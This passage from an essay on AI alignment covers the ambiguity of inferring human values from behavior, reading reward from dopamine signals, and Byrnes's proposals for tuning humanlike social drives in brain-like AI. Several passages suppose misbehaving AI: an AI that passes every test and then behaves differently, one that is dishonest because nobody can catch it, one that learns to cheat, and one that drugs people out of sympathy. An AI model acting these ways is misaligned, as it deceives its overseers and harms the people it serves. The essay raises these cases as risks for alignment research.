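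Many pairs of planner and reward function fit any given behavior. Suppose the commuter from the bakery buys a cinnamon bun every morning. She may like buns and be good at getting what she likes. She may hate buns and always do the opposite of what would serve her. Or she may want nothing and have a planner that makes her buy buns whatever her reward function is. All three accounts predict the same purchases, so an observer couldn't tell them apart even by knowing what she would do in every possible situation.

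An AI trying to help a person could make a serious mistake. Whatever it does, there is some reward function that fits the person's behavior and under which the AI's choice is at least half as bad as the worst one it could have made.

Scientists often resolve such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest one doesn't help. The account in which the commuter wants nothing is very short, because it is little more than a list of what she does. The account in which she hates buns and acts against her own interests is about as short as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs.

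The sensible account probably needs a longer program than the account in which she wants nothing, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to explain why. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claims about the strange accounts for any reasonable programming language, but give only informal arguments that the sensible account is more complex.

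People still guess one another's wishes fairly well, and often agree about who is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behavior. They call these *normative assumptions*, and think an AI would need some too. One such assumption might be that the plans people make when calm reflect their values better than what they do during a craving.

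The proof is about behavior, so brain recordings could rule out some accounts. They might show that the commuter's brain assigns a high value to buns, which would count against the idea that she hates them. But recordings can't replace every normative assumption. Suppose they showed that the gain κ from Zhang and colleagues' model was tripling the pull of a cue. If the commuter was hungry and the cue was a bakery, most people would say that she really did want a bun more. But most would call the extra pull a distortion if the cue was an ashtray and she was trying to quit smoking, even though the mechanism could be the same.

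### Modeling people's biases

Researchers can make progress by assuming that people have particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as planning only a short way ahead. They also modeled *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly.

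Suppose a drug is worth 6 and the benefits of staying sober are worth 10 but arrive a day later. A simple hyperbolic formula divides each value by 1 plus the delay in days. Five days ahead, the drug is worth 6/6, or 1, and staying sober is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, so the person plans to stay sober. On the day, the drug is worth 6 and staying sober is worth 10/2, or 5, so the person takes the drug. This formula explains both the plan and the relapse without any change in the person's values. Under the standard model, if the person relapsed every time, the relapses would be evidence that they preferred the drug.

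But a model can correct only for the biases that its designers include. If a dealer still stood near the user's cue, this model could attribute the jump from 55 to 90 percent to the drug being available sooner there. To account for a cue-driven urge, it would need a separate term, and its designers would have to decide that the term wasn't part of the user's values.

A more flexible approach has a program start with a mostly rational planner and adjust it based on people's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann find this promising. The approach depends on people being close to rational, an assumption that is reasonable for someone choosing lunch but weaker for someone in the middle of a craving.

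Byrnes has broader doubts about inverse reinforcement learning, though he isn't certain of them. An AI that learns about the world from scratch would have a huge number of unlabeled patterns in its world model, and someone would have to work out which ones represented a human being and what that person wanted. He also suspects that the method won't work with brain-like AI, and that the algorithms it does work with will be much less powerful. And he isn't convinced that an AI would be safe just because it learned what a person wanted at the moment and wanted the same thing. If that person was craving a drug, for example, the AI would want them to have it.

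### Calculating reward from dopamine

If dopamine carries the prediction error, a researcher might be able to work backward from it to the reward. Rearranging the temporal-difference equation gives

r = δ − γV(next) + V(now)

The researcher would measure δ in dopamine neurons, estimate the values from what the animal had already learned, and calculate r. Mineault and colleagues suggest that this might avoid the need for full inverse reinforcement learning, and think combining the two approaches might reduce the ambiguity of behavior.

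Drugs could easily make this method give the wrong reward. Suppose a drug has an ordinary reward of 1 and also adds Redish's surge of 0.5 to the prediction error. The first dose produces an error of 1.5. The animal expected nothing beforehand and nothing comes afterward, so the researcher calculates a reward of 1.5 instead of 1.

Further doses make the mistake worse if learning can't cancel the surge:

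| Value the animal has learned for the drug | Prediction error from the next dose | Reward the researcher calculates | Ordinary reward from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

The rising figures might make the researcher suspicious, because the doses are identical. But a drug can also become more rewarding for other reasons, such as a shift in the user's set point. If learning can cancel the surge, as the blocking experiment with cocaine suggests, the calculated reward stays at 1.5. That figure is less inaccurate than the rising ones, but it gives the researcher no reason to suspect an error.

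An engineer who built the result into an AI would turn a fault in the brain's learning signal into part of the AI's reward function. The AI would overvalue the drug even without a surge, because its reward function would set the drug's worth at 1.5 or 6.5.

Researchers can misjudge natural rewards too. Berridge and Robinson's most dopamine-depleted rats still licked their lips at sugar, but a researcher who relied on their dopamine would conclude that sugar was worth almost nothing to them. A researcher who recorded from the tail of the striatum, where Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine signals that track movement, might conclude that mice find turning left rewarding. If the learning rate depends on the time between rewards, as Burke and colleagues found in 2026, a researcher who assumes a fixed rate will misjudge what the animal expects and therefore the reward.

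Checking the calculated reward against a separate sign of liking, such as a rat licking its lips at a taste, would catch some of these mistakes. This would be harder for compassion or pride, which have no equivalent sign. Mineault and colleagues also point out that most studies of reward in people use simple gambling and money tasks, which reveal little about innate rewards. People's rewards also change with age, so data from teenagers might not apply to adults.

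### Tracing the circuits

Researchers could also look for the circuits that produce rewards. The best example so far is in young songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond almost millisecond by millisecond to how well each attempt copies an older bird's song. Researchers have traced the signal from the areas that store the memory of that song to the dopamine neurons, and on to the circuits that adjust the young bird's singing.

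Birdsong is unusually easy to study because researchers can record the older bird's song, which the young bird is trying to match, and compare it with the young bird's attempts. They can then check whether the young bird's dopamine neurons respond as they should. Researchers have no comparable record of the goal of human compassion.

A songbird raised by a different tutor learns a different song, so its genes can't specify the notes. They supply a way to choose a tutor, remember its song and reward singing that closely matches it. If human approval works similarly, an engineer who wanted to copy it would need to copy the process by which people choose whom to admire. The AI's values would then depend heavily on whom it met.

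To do this in mammals, Mineault and colleagues suggest mapping which parts of the cortex send signals to dopamine areas, and then combining large studies of behavior, genetics and different species. Researchers have made some progress on social drives. They have identified circuits for loneliness in mice, and David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of neurons in the hypothalamus that helps control mating.

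Even with a complete map, a researcher could mistake wanting for value. They might trace a connection from the central amygdala to the dopamine system, stimulate it, see a rat approach a metal rod, and naturally label the circuit as a reward for touching the rod. Nguyen and Berridge reached a different conclusion only because the rod gave shocks and they also tested whether the rats would work for the stimulation alone. Every candidate reward circuit would need similar tests.

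### Can an engineer keep only the good parts?

Suppose researchers overcame these problems and produced an accurate list of human rewards. An engineer could write the AI's reward as a sum, with a weight for each drive:

total reward = a × sympathy + b × approval + c × spite + …

Setting c to zero would remove the reward for spite and leave the other terms unchanged. Byrnes thinks that compassion for friends and pleasure in an enemy's suffering work in similar ways, but that a designer can separate them. The designer could set the AI to treat everyone as a friend. He thinks the AI could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

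Leaving out the bodily drives is even easier, because most of the rewards that drugs exploit in people have no use in a machine. The mechanism that amplifies wanting until it becomes compulsive is not itself one of the rewards.

However, some useful and harmful motives may come from the same mechanism. In Byrnes's account, sympathy includes enjoying a friend's good feeling, and approval is the special case in which that feeling is about oneself. An engineer who installed the mechanism for sympathy might therefore also get the desire for approval, along with the temptation to flatter. Byrnes wants both sympathy and the desire for approval, but he says other good and bad social drives may turn out to be "profoundly inextricable".

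Removing spite could also have side effects. Byrnes thinks people understand one another partly by briefly simulating what the other person feels, so an AI that couldn't feel anything like spite might misread a spiteful person. He suggests including such emotions at a very low level or only during training, or finding another way for the AI to recognize them. The first option would bring back a little of what the engineer was trying to remove.

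### Getting the strengths right

Even a good set of drives could go wrong if one was too strong. Byrnes warns that an AI with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, since it would care only about how people felt. It would then have caused billions of addictions without being addicted itself. The approval drive is supposed to prevent this by making the AI care about being the kind of agent that respects people's wishes.

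Byrnes reasons that some intermediate strength of sympathy should work, since extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, but he doesn't know what that strength is. He points out that people vary in the strength of their drives, and that those at either extreme of almost any drive tend to have serious psychological problems. He hopes to learn more by working out which drives explain differences in human personality.

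Suppose carrying a neighbor's shopping gives the neighbor 10 units of pleasure and takes the AI 2 points of effort. The AI will help only if its weight on sympathy is more than 0.2. Secretly drugging the neighbor would give 40 units of pleasure but lower the AI's self-respect by 20 points, so the AI will do it if the weight is more than 0.5. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.5 produces a helpful AI that doesn't drug people.

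Then the AI invents a drug that gives 1,000 units of pleasure. It will now drug the neighbor at any weight above 0.02, so no weight makes it both carry the shopping and leave the neighbor alone. A designer could prevent this by counting no more than 50 units of pleasure per person, which would make any weight between 0.2 and 0.4 safe again. The human body may impose a similar limit that a list of drives wouldn't include.

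Testing would find some of these problems, but there could be a great many combinations of drive strengths to test. Ten drives with five possible strengths each would need 50 tests if they acted independently, but almost 10 million if they all affected one another. An AI could also pass every test and behave differently afterward. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but is indifferent to people.

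### Human drives outside human lives

If an AI were like a human in every respect, its designers could predict its behavior by looking at people. Byrnes calls this the easy kind of safety argument and says it won't be available, because an AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. It might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person has neurons, and nobody knows how that would affect its motives. Designers would instead have to understand how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions. Byrnes says this would take a whole textbook, which nobody has written.

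Researchers will probably also have to work with an incomplete copy of the brain's reward circuitry. Byrnes suggests that they might realistically hope to understand the 20 percent of the circuitry that produces 80 percent of human social behavior. The missing circuits could include some that limit reward, such as whatever makes approval from a reliable admirer less rewarding.

Human sympathy also depends on cues that might not suit an AI. Byrnes thinks that innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and ways of moving help people learn whom to care about. An AI with poor versions of these detectors might ignore people it knew only through text, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A designer can use existing software to detect faces and voices, but would still have to make sure that the AI cared about the right beings.

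A superintelligent AI would also differ from people in power. Byrnes says that when he feels tempted to be dishonest, he often imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. This works among people who can catch and shame one another, but a superintelligent AI might know that nobody could ever catch it. But people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though they don't expect either one to expose them. After going back and forth for a long time, Byrnes concluded that some forms of pride could survive a huge difference in power, but only if the designers set them up correctly.

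Raising the AI in a loving family wouldn't be enough. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees like children, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. Byrnes thinks a loving upbringing would probably work for an AI that already had the right social drives, though he doubts it is necessary. But a brain-like AI would keep learning after its upbringing, as people do. If cheating was rewarding in the wider world, the AI could learn to cheat however well its programmers had raised it.

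Companies might also undo a careful selection of drives. Byrnes expects competition to favor replacing generous AIs with selfish and ruthless ones. Engineers could put spite back after removing it, and a company that found a little compulsive wanting made its agents work harder would have a reason to add some.
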